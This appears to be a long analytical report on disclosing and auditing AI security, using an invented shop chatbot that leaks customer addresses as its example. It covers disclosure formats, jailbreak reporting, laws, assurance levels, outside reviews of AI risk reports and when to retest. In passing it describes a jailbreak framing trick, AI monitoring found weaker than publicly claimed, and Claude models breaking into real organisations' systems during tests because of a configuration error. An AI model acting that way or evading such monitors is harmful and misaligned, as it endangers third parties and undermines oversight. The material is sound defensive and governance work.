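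Software would generate most of the card while building the product. It would copy version numbers and settings from the systems that hold them, check the result against a fixed list of fields and sign it. A company could then automatically block the release of any product whose card lacks a security contact or lists a hazard but not what has been done about it. Gebru and colleagues, by contrast, didn't want anyone to automate datasheets, because filling them in by hand makes people reflect on their data. Both views can be right, because reflection helps a team notice that its data contains medical records, while a rate limit copied from the live settings is more reliable than one that somebody remembers. The signature shows only who issued the card and that nobody has altered it since, so a signed card can still contain false statements.

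The proposal requires only some of the information it criticises other cards for omitting. It treats a general overview of the system as essential, but details of the hosting platform, the software that runs the model and open-source components such as document databases as optional. The probability score also needs a fuller definition. Sidhpurwala and colleagues define it as the chance that a hazard occurs given an input, but they don't say what kind of input to use, and a polite question is very different from a practised attack.

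Their worked example still lacks the test results needed to judge a fix. In it, users of an imaginary health chatbot get dangerous medical advice by framing their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The developer assigns the hazard a number, changes a safeguard and the system prompt, tests the fix and publishes version 1.3 of the card. In the new entry, the developer names the hazard and the affected components and reports having "strengthened guardrails", but gives no attack success rate from before or after the change. The link to the incident report is internal. If the entry also described the attack attempts and reported that, say, 40 of 200 worked before the fix and 3 of 200 after it, a buyer could judge the improvement and an auditor could try to reproduce it.

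## What should a standard security disclosure contain?

A disclosure format helps an auditor if it has a field for each link of the audit chain: the requirement, the threat model, the test, the measured value, the decision rule and the evidence. Several structured formats cover parts of the chain, but none has fields for everything a reader needs to interpret a leakage rate.

### AI bills of materials

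A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. When someone finds a flaw in a component, a company can search its SBOMs for every product that contains that component. An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets. The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. SPDX gained profiles for AI and datasets in April 2024. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) lists evaluation metrics, limitations and evidence of compliance among the things the AI profile can record. CycloneDX has fields for a metric's value and confidence interval.

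In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum elements for these lists. They include the system's version, the flow of data between its components and the sensitivity of its datasets. A buyer could learn from the online shop's list that the support chatbot reads the order database, from which an address might leak. Another element, "Security metrics", has a description that specifies no metric, attacker or number of attempts. Its only example is "robustness (resilience against third-party manipulation)", so two suppliers could complete this element with numbers that nobody can compare.

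More general guidance adds little on this point. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) with partners in July. It applies to all software, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) notes that AI may need additional elements. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compares the fields of its own security framework, AIRS, with the two main formats and reports minimal overlap with CycloneDX 1.6. Even in AIRS, jailbreak results and test settings are optional.

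Developers also leave many of the existing fields empty. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an OWASP tool to generate CycloneDX files for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54.3 out of 100, but this overstates how complete the files are, because every file received the 20 points for required fields such as its serial number. The model-card fields, worth 30 points, were on average 19.5% complete. Nearly every file had a description of the model, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. The score is based on whether a field has an entry, so false entries count as much as true ones.

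An AI bill of materials is therefore most useful for identifying what was tested. It can also record a measured value, but it has no suitable field for the assumed attacker or the pass mark.

### Controls and evaluations

NIST's Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) is a machine-readable format for controls and the results of assessing them. With it, an assessor can link a finding to a control, attach evidence, and record when they collected the evidence and when it expires. NIST already publishes its SP 800-53 catalogue in OSCAL, so it could do the same with the AI overlays it is drafting.

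*OSCAL export for AI governance policies*, a guide from the software vendor Glacis, describes how the company's product turns each AI control into a finding marked "satisfied" or "not-satisfied". Compliance software can read these findings easily, but like a bare "pass", they leave out the measured result. An assessor who wants to include a leakage rate has to put it in free text or a custom field.

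For the middle links, the most useful precedent is a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a 28-item checklist for benchmarks on chemical and biological risks. Some items are alternatives, such as those for answers graded by people and those for answers graded by a model. Developers report the threat model, the exact model version, which safeguards were on, the number of runs and the uncertainty of the result. They also state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern, which amounts to a decision rule. Outsiders can use the checklist too, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies it to three model reports from spring 2025.

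McCaslin and colleagues think that extending STREAM to cybersecurity would be relatively straightforward. Most of its items would suit leakage tests, but the baseline would need to change. STREAM mainly compares models with human performance, which makes sense for a biology exam. For a leakage test, developers would instead need to report how often guessing alone would produce the secret. STREAM also has developers report the number of test items and runs, but it has no separate item for how many tries an attacker gets at one target.

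STREAM (McCaslin et al.) is designed to assess how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A developer could therefore score well by describing a weak test in full detail, such as one made up of fifty non-adversarial questions.

### Why software disclosure fits AI poorly

These formats mostly describe what a developer or assessor knew at the time of a test, but outsiders find more flaws later. In ordinary software, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the vendor privately, gives it time to release a fix and then publishes. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell and Ghosh, 2024) explains why this process, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, doesn't transfer easily to AI.

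AI flaws are often statistical. Users expect a spam filter to miss the occasional email, so a single miss isn't a flaw, but an easy way to get any email past the filter is. Even a real flaw can be hard to reproduce. Suppose a prompt makes a shop's chatbot leak an address in 5% of attempts. An engineer who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing no leak, and could honestly close the report as "not reproducible". The engineer would need 59 independent attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak. A useful report of a flaw or a fix therefore gives both the number of attempts and the number of successes.

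The system may also have changed by the time the engineer looks. Cattell and Ghosh note that users of an online service often can't see which version they are using, and that outsiders can't reproduce a problem once the vendor has changed the model. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2025) adds that developers usually keep their models and data confidential, which makes it hard to share a working example. Many attacks also work on models from several vendors, and it may be unclear who is responsible for the weakness.

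A weakness may also have no patch, so a developer might have to retrain the model or narrow its purpose. Some weaknesses have no known remedy. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) think developers can overstate this problem. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across disciplines, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

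### Flaw reports designed for AI

Cattell and Ghosh proposed a replacement called coordinated flaw disclosure. The developer states the model's purpose in a model card, researchers report statistically valid departures from that purpose, and an adjudication process decides which reports count. Organisers tried this at the DEF CON 32 hacking conference in 2024, with an independent panel to mediate disputes. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites the event as evidence that the approach is feasible.

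Longpre and colleagues also surveyed 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. A researcher whose attack worked on several companies' models might have to complete a different form for each company. FLARE-AI, their open-source alternative, has 6 required fields and up to 30 in total. It shows only relevant questions and can send one machine-readable report to several developers, coordinators and databases.

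Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations while developing FLARE-AI. In some sessions, security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had found before, and ran into problems such as ambiguous terms and the lack of an "unknown" option. Longpre and colleagues fixed these problems, but haven't yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

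FLARE-AI's sample report describes the 2024 attack that recovered the final layers of OpenAI's Ada and Babbage models. It has fields for the attacker's access, the attacker's aim and the steps to reproduce the attack, so it conveys much of a threat model. But the measured error appears only in the free-text description, although FLARE-AI has an optional field for statistical validation. The structured fields give a severity of "high" and a prevalence of "uncommon". The affected-system field lists GPT-3.5-Turbo, although the results described are for Ada and Babbage. FLARE-AI uses that field to route reports, so a mistake in it could send a report to the wrong people.

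Better disclosure forms help only if developers accept the reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both companies required non-disclosure agreements for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and Anthropic's also covered flaws it had already fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they had. Anthropic had recently opened a better channel for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anyone could use it without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected vendors and publish at a time coordinated with Anthropic.

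Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports against one rubric, notify every affected developer and publish statistics after a limited embargo. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers and would probably submit reports to the clearinghouse. Ordinary software has had a similar body since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center in the United States, which coordinates fixes between vendors. FLARE-AI can already send reports to CERT, but developers are free to ignore them.

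### What the law requires

Legal and quasi-legal disclosure duties focus on the most powerful models and on catastrophic harm. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), signatories give the EU's AI Office a Model Report that covers systemic risks, why the developer considers them acceptable, and any external evaluations.

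California's frontier AI transparency act, SB 53, which the state passed in September 2025, relies more on publication. Large developers publish a framework that includes their cybersecurity measures for protecting model weights, as Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* explains. With each new model, they also publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Other information goes to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

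| Disclosure | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU Model Report | AI Office | By the time the model goes on the market, and normally at least every six months for a developer's most capable models |
| SB 53 framework | The public | Updated every year |
| SB 53 transparency report | The public | Before release |
| SB 53 summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Cal OES | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
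| SB 53 critical incident report | Cal OES, or a public-safety authority in an emergency | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) notes that incident reports and internal risk summaries are exempt from California's public records law, though from 2027 Cal OES will publish anonymised annual summaries of incidents. According to McGuireWoods (2025), the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for false or misleading statements. The risk of a penalty gives buyers some reason to trust what developers publish under the act.

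Neither regime sets fixed fields for security test results or requires a leakage rate. The incident-reporting duties also have gaps. According to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, lawmakers narrowed some categories of critical incident to those that cause actual harm. The category covering stolen model weights, for example, requires a developer to report the theft only if it leads to death or injury. Bieringer and colleagues similarly criticise the AI Act because its incident reports concern the harm rather than the security weakness behind it. None of the disclosures in the table would cover the shop's leaked addresses.

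### A complete leakage record

The record below is an illustration with invented values. It applies the shop's rewritten requirement and shows the closest existing place for each entry.

| Field | Invented entry | Closest existing place |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Support chatbot 4.2, with the supplier's model version and hashes of the system prompt and filter settings | AI bills of materials |
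| Asset | Other customers' home addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in the order database | G7 elements on data flow and sensitivity |
| Requirement | The chatbot must not show these details to another customer | OSCAL |
| Threat model | A fraudster wants the details and knows the target's full name | STREAM and FLARE-AI |
| Access | An ordinary customer account, text only | FLARE-AI |
| Metric | Share of targets for whom at least one detail appears in a reply | CycloneDX and SPDX |
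| Attempts | 1,000 targets, with one conversation of up to 20 messages for each | STREAM for the number of targets, but no field for attempts per target |
| Guessing baseline | 0 of 1,000 when the tester repeats the conversations with the target's record removed | No dedicated field |
| Result | 2 of 1,000, or 0.2% (exact 95% interval: 0.02% to 0.72%) | STREAM and CycloneDX |
| Decision rule | Pass if the upper end of the interval is below 1%, fixed on 12 October 2026; the first complete run decides | STREAM |
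| Verdict | Pass | OSCAL |
| Tester | A security firm that the shop chose and paid | OSCAL for the name, but no field for who paid |
| Test dates | 2 to 4 November 2026 | OSCAL |
| Expiry | 2 February 2027, or any earlier change to the model, system prompt, filters or database access | OSCAL for the date, but no field for the changes |
| Evidence | The tester holds the prompts, replies and scoring code, and publishes a hash of the files | OSCAL |

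The guessing baseline shows how often the scoring software would report a leak when the chatbot had nothing to leak. If the invented customers' email addresses were their names at a common provider, the chatbot might guess some of them. The tester should make the customers' details random, so that any match in the baseline run is probably a scoring error, such as counting the shop's own phone number as a customer's.

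Four entries have no dedicated field in any of these formats: the number of attempts per target, the guessing baseline, who paid for the test, and the changes that would invalidate the result. These omissions matter because a rate of 0.2% would mean something different if the attacker had one message instead of 20. The other entries have fields, but in different formats, so a reader would have to combine several documents and check that they all describe version 4.2.

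Standards writers could build on CycloneDX or OSCAL, since both allow custom fields. The main task is to agree on names and definitions. Software could then reject any record that gives a leakage rate without the number of attempts. *AIBoMGen* (2026) reports that competing and sometimes incompatible formats already confuse developers, which is a good reason not to invent another.

Each record covers one asset and one attacker. If the supplier trained the shop's model on private data, it would need separate records for that data, showing the extraction and membership inference results side by side.

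### Public and restricted fields

The strongest reason to keep security results private is that they could help attackers. The attack scripts and the two successful conversations would give a fraudster a tested method. The rest of the record would help much less, though an attacker would learn that leaks are possible and roughly how much effort they take.

A standard can protect sensitive details by separating public fields from restricted ones. McCaslin and colleagues advise developers to leave such details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from that party. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) similarly recommends redacted public summaries and a confidential annex on insider threats for regulators. It notes that companies rarely publish penetration-test reports, for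 much the same reason. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect cybersecurity, but they must describe and justify what they remove and keep the full version for five years.

Developers might restrict whatever embarrasses them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that current non-disclosure agreements do more to protect companies' reputations than the public. A standard should therefore specify in advance which fields a developer may restrict. In the shop's record, those would be the scripts, the replies and the system prompt. The result, the number of attempts and the decision rule would be public, except during a short embargo while the shop fixes a serious flaw. The published hash would let a later auditor confirm that nobody had altered the restricted files.

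Restricted files also need protection. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central store of unfixed flaws would be an attractive target, and FLARE-AI doesn't keep reports by default. Leaving each set of files with its tester would avoid one large target, but some testers may have weak security.

The other common objection is cost. Filling in the record takes about an hour, but the test it reports can take up to 40,000 messages, including the baseline. A small developer could run fewer conversations and report the wider interval. With no leaks in 100 conversations, for example, the exact 95% interval extends to 3.6%. That wouldn't meet the shop's 1% limit, but it would be more useful to a buyer than an empty field. "Not tested" should also be a valid entry, because it is honest and costs nothing. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* supports reusing recent evaluations, and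 a supplier could similarly test the shared parts of a chatbot once for all its customers. Each shop would still have to test its own connection to its order database.

*California SB 53* (2025) requires a less demanding transparency report from developers with revenue below $500 million. That may be reasonable for catastrophic risks, which the California Legislature associated mainly with the largest developers, although the bill also finds that smaller companies' models may pose such risks in future. Revenue is a poor guide to the harm from leaked data, since a two-person company may run the chatbot for an HIV clinic. A leakage standard should therefore base the minimum number of attempts on the sensitivity of the data rather than the size of the company.

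## What can an outside auditor verify, and for how long?

An outside auditor who receives the shop's leakage record, with the prompts, replies and scoring code, can recount the two leaks. With a copy of chatbot 4.2, the auditor can also rerun the test. Neither check shows whether customers are still talking to version 4.2 or whether the shop runs an untested second chatbot. Answering those questions takes more access, and the answers may be out of date within days.

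### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of companies that build the most capable AI systems. At each higher level, auditors get more access and rely less on trust.

| Level | Access and duration | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Queries to several versions of one system, with safeguards on and off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
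| 2, moderate | Months. Partial access to the insides of key systems, some training data, logs, incident records and staff interviews | The samples are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure |
| 3, high | Years. Full access to all models, training data and relevant internal messages, with continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | There were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size |
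| 4, very high | Continuous. Several audit teams, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only Level 1 achievable immediately. They expected Level 2 to be ready by mid-2026 and thought Levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027. They estimate, with what they call great uncertainty, that Level 1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, Level 2 $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits.

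An online shop would not pay those prices for a support chatbot, so it would have to rely on an audit of the company that supplies its model. The level of that audit determines which leakage tests the auditor could have run. At Level 1, the auditor can attack the running system and read its token probabilities. The auditor can then calculate how easily a suspected passage can be extracted, but has to guess which passages were in the training data. At Level 2, the auditor has part of the training data and can run the standard extraction test on a sample. The auditor would need the full access of Level 3 to look for secrets that a dishonest trainer has hidden behind one particular prompt.

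An auditor's correct findings about one system can also be wrong for the company as a whole. Suppose a developer runs 40 systems, two of which leak customer data, and the auditor examines five chosen at random. The chance of missing both leaky systems is (35 × 34) / (40 × 39), or about 76%. If the developer chooses the five, the chance may be higher. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar problem with model theft. A company may protect its public service well but store its model weights on a badly secured server, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested. They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

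### What the existing schemes examine

Several schemes already give companies something to show buyers. One is ISO/IEC 42001 certification, in which an independent body checks how an organisation manages AI. Its auditors read policies and risk assessments and interview staff, but they don't have to test AI systems by attacking them. Certificates for ISO management standards usually last three years, with a shorter audit each year. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) classes ISO/IEC 42001 with guidance that organisations mainly use to govern themselves.

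The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) covers an AI controls matrix with 18 domains. One control requires an independent assessment at least once a year, and the guidelines say companies should repeat it after significant changes. They call for adversarial testing only "where applicable", so a company could decide that it doesn't apply. The assessors must be independent of the teams that build and run the system. A company's internal audit department could meet that condition, although Brundage and colleagues think such departments aren't independent enough to provide credible assurance.

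The Alliance also runs an assurance programme called STAR for AI. When it started in 2025, companies reached the first level by assessing themselves against the matrix, and the second by adding an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Neither level requires an outsider to attack the system.

AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, requires adversarial testing at least every three months. The AI Underwriting Company, which created the standard, also insures AI agents, so it can lose money if it certifies weak agents and then insures them. But it also benefits from selling certificates.

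TS 104 216, the companion to ETSI's baseline standard, may eventually give Europe another option. In January 2026 Wired-Gov described it as still in development, and it doesn't appear to have been published since.

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Who assesses | Does the scheme require an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the organisation manages AI | An independent certification body | No |
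| AI controls matrix | Controls in 18 domains | Anyone independent of the teams that build and run the system | Only "where applicable" |
| STAR for AI | The same controls, plus AI management at the second level | The company, plus a certification body at the second level | No |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the controls around it | An outside auditor and outside testers | Yes, at least every three months |
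| ETSI TS 104 216 | Conformance with ETSI's baseline standard | Not settled | Not settled |

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is still useful to the shop because it is evidence that the supplier assigns responsibility for risks and reviews them, which makes it more likely that somebody will retest the model after an update. However, it doesn't include a leakage rate, and a buyer who sees "certified" on a supplier's website could easily assume that someone had tried to break in. The quickest way to check is to ask the supplier which attacks the assessor ran and how many succeeded.

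### A trial of an assurance process

Few methods for evaluating AI come with evidence that they work in practice. Kim and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, built a prototype for outside assessors and tried it on two systems that organisations were really using. The prototype has four parts:

- A table of who is responsible for what at each stage, from the first idea to monitoring after release.
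- Interview questions for each group involved, including managers, developers, users and the people the system affects.
- A maturity matrix, which grades both the organisation's process and the results against good practice.
- A report template based on business accounting, with recommendations for improvement.

The research team applied the assessment process to a tool that tags business documents at a large private company and to one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance, then interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance. The process worked in both organisations and revealed problems specific to each system. The trials also showed that assessors need room to adapt the process and that the timing of an assessment matters.

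Kim and colleagues call these findings early evidence and want larger, longer studies. The people who designed the process also ran both trials, and the experts judged how usable it seemed without using it at length. Two cases can show that a process finds problems, but not that it finds more than an ordinary review would. For an auditable framework, the most useful next experiment would have two teams grade the same system separately and compare results.

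The interviews could alert the assessor to possible leaks that the leakage test scripts in the annex don't cover. For example, an engineer might mention that the chatbot can also read the returns database.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, has reviewed several reports by Anthropic on the risks from its own models. These reviews show how much an outsider's conclusion can depend on access, although they aren't about leakage.

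In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) assessed Anthropic's case that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers didn't intend. They tentatively agreed, mainly because the models weren't capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could not have known this.

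Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge the evidence in it but couldn't check that evidence against the underlying records. Anthropic could also have redacted their review or stopped its publication, though it did neither.

METR had far more non-public data for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. The October review addressed a different question, so the extra access may not explain the more critical finding. A review can also change the document under review. Earlier, in May, METR (2026) judged that a previous Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It published both its original review and an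 updated one that anticipated changes to the report.

Publication terms also vary between companies. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, in The Straits Times, covers a visit to OpenAI by one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety non-profits.

| Review | What the reviewers could see | What the company could keep from the public |
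|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, misalignment | The internal risk report | Anything, including the whole review |
| Anthropic, automated research | The private report and extensive other data | Non-public details, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them |
| OpenAI, monitoring system | Internal code, documents and some staff | The full 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, and the reviewers couldn't disclose redactions by themselves |

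METR's right to disclose that material was redacted is a good minimum for leakage audits. Readers need to know whether a finding depends on something they can't see. If reviewers can't mention redactions, readers can't tell whether a summary with no bad news means that there was none or that the company removed it.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk about auditing, because companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify or falsify, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Her objection is convincing for the risks she discusses. It is weaker for leakage, because an auditor can falsify a claim such as "fewer than 1% of records leak to this attacker". It still applies to any company that only promises to "protect personal data".

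### Choosing, paying and trusting the auditor

The company being evaluated usually chooses its evaluator. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, cites experts who see this as a threat to independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. That removes one conflict of interest, but evaluators may still want the company to invite them back.

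Payment creates the same difficulty. Brundage and colleagues want fees that don't depend on the findings, but they point out that an auditor may still expect to lose future work if its report is harsh. Under rules in other industries, a client often counts as a threat to an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. If all its clients paid equal fees, a firm would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and there are barely that many leading AI developers. The firm could take on other clients, or the limit could be higher for AI auditors.

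They also propose waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, public registers of financial ties, and standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for lenient terms. At Level 3, somebody other than the audited company has to pay for the audit. An oversight body could revoke the accreditation of bad auditors, as one such body does for the auditors of US public companies. If that body also collected the fees and assigned the auditors, companies could no longer reward a lenient auditor.

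Independent testers can make mistakes that cause real harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. An outside partner had built the tests and told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Similarly, if a tester gives an agent real customer records and a working email account in a leakage test, a successful attack is a real data breach. The tester can avoid this by using invented records and an email address that the tester controls.

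The same episode shows that preparing for an outside review can expose gaps before the auditor reads anything. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts for such incidents and found three, but the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the omission while preparing material for METR, and the missing set contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

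Deep access also makes auditors worth attacking. METR (2026) reports that in March intruders stole a key for using public AI models, and that in May intruders probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

One remedy is to keep the auditor's work on the company's premises and equipment. The visitors to OpenAI were escorted and used company devices that never left the building. That protects OpenAI's secrets, but it could let a company watch the tests and learn what to fix before the next audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure environments that prevent leaks in both directions. OpenMined has tested its PySyft software, designed for this purpose, with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only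 on small systems that weren't in real use.

Even an auditor with generous access may not see customer data, which a leakage audit needs most. According to CNA, six METR staff now have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data. That exception is reasonable, since customers didn't agree to let METR read their chats, but an auditor on the same terms couldn't count leaks in real conversations. The auditor could instead plant invented customers in the live database, or write a search program for the company to run on its logs, and state in the report that nobody outside the company had seen the logs. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues advise auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may do when a client withholds its accounts.

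### A theorem about guardrails

Even a perfect audit describes only how a system behaved in the past. In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev that, in his words, "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". Guardrails are the rules, filters and other controls that stop a system from responding to forbidden requests. If this is right, no auditor can certify that a chatbot will resist every prompt.

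The proof extends a famous result by Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that no consistent, finite set of rules powerful enough for arithmetic can prove every true statement about it. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, follows a later version of that result by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the shortest program that can print a given text. The argument has five steps:

1. Take the set of prompts that a policy forbids. The set is infinite, because adding harmless words to a forbidden prompt makes a longer one.
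2. Imagine a checker that confirms a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify.
3. For a forbidden prompt x and a number n, consider the statement "every program that prints x is longer than n bits". There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt, so the statement is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
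4. Suppose the checker could confirm the statement for some prompt. A program could then go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and print the first prompt for which the checker confirms it.
5. That search program is short, because n takes only about log₂(n) bits to write down and the rest of the program stays the same. For a large enough n, the program is shorter than n bits, yet it has printed a prompt that supposedly needs a longer program. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm any of these true statements.

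For example, if n is a million, writing it takes 20 bits. If the rest of the search program takes 10,000 bits, the whole program of 10,020 bits would print a prompt that no program under a million bits can print.

This version assumes prompts of unlimited length and unlimited computing power. Vassilev gives a second version for real systems, which can read only a limited amount of text at once. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so they could all be checked in principle, but there are far too many to check in practice. The second version is also less complete. In one of its two cases, short programs can print every forbidden prompt, so the statement in step 3 is false. The checker is right never to confirm it, so in this case the proof hasn't found a true statement that the checker fails to confirm.

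The theorem is narrower than the announcement suggests. The truths that the checker can't confirm are about how long a program has to be to print a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful or whether a filter would stop it. A filter that blocks every message can't confirm any of these truths either, yet no attack gets past it. Concluding that some attack will always succeed requires assuming that a useful chatbot must accept varied language and that no fixed rules can separate all the harmful wording from the harmless. That is very plausible, and the adaptive attacks that defeated one published defence after another are better evidence for it than the theorem is.

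Even if Vassilev's broader conclusion is right, a certificate could still include most of the claims that would be useful. The proof does not establish how often attacks succeed, what resources they need or how to find them. It is equally consistent with a chatbot that leaks once in a billion conversations and one that leaks in half of its conversations. The proof rules out the claim that "no prompt can make this chatbot reveal an address", but a certificate could still report that "fewer than 1% of records leaked to a fraudster with 20 messages".

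The proof also concerns information that a system holds and has to protect against prompting. If the shop's order database returns only the logged-in customer's orders, no wording can make the chatbot fetch a neighbour's address unless the database itself has a flaw. Restricting the database this way is probably a better investment for the shop than another filter. An auditor can check the permission with ordinary software tests, and the finding will last until somebody changes it.

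Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating the system to block them, and preparing to limit the damage when one succeeds. The aim is to make a new attack require more resources than an attacker has. This suggests that a certificate should report how much effort testers needed to break the system, and should be withdrawn when that effort falls too low.

### When to test again

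An audit can be out of date by the time it is published. The reviewers who visited OpenAI assessed its monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, but OpenAI was already expanding the system during their visit, and the public summary came out in October. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its live safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes.

Suppose the shop's supplier updates its model every week, and each update has a 2% chance of seriously weakening the protection against leaks. The chance that the protection survives is 0.98¹³, or 77%, after three months and 0.98⁵², or 35%, after a year. The 2% is invented, but for a product that changes this often, an annual audit would be a poor guide for much of the year.

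Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to state the conditions on which it depends, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changes. They acknowledge that nobody has agreed which changes are big enough to matter. The shop's leakage record already has an expiry date and a list of such changes. A fuller set of rules might be:

| What happens | What to do |
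|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model, or the shop changes the system prompt or filters | Repeat the full test |
| The chatbot gets a new tool, such as email | Rewrite the threat model, then test whether data can leave through the tool |
| The chatbot gets access to another database | Check the permissions, then test with invented records from that database |
| Someone publishes a new kind of attack | Run that attack on the current version |
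| The shop finds a real leak | Suspend the certificate, fix the cause and repeat the full test |
| Nothing changes for three months | Repeat the full test with new scripts |

A new attack is the easiest of these to overlook because it changes nothing in the shop's own records. The shop may also miss a change of model, so its contract should require the supplier to announce updates in advance.

Full tests are expensive, and continuous monitoring can cover the time between them. Suppose the shop's true leakage rate is 0.2%, and software runs 50 of the scripted conversations every night. If an update raises the rate to 5%, the chance of at least one leak that night is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. If the rate rises only to 1%, the chance is 39% on the first night and 97% within a week.

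The alarm needs a threshold, though, because even at the accepted rate of 0.2%, about one night in ten will produce a leak. If every leak triggered a full retest, the shop would soon switch the alarm off. Waiting for two leaks in one night reduces false alarms to about one every seven months, but the chance of detecting the rise to 5% on the first night falls to 72%. An auditor should therefore ask whether monitoring exists, what triggers the alarm, and what the shop did the last time it went off.

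Brundage and colleagues propose monitoring a chatbot's behaviour continuously, reviewing releases and incidents as they happen, and examining things that change more slowly, such as a company's decision-making, once or twice a year.

A drawback of repeated testing is that developers learn the test. NIST's 2026 testbed uses sequestered data, which is test material that developers can't see. NIST's face-recognition tests have worked this way for years. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on images that it keeps private.

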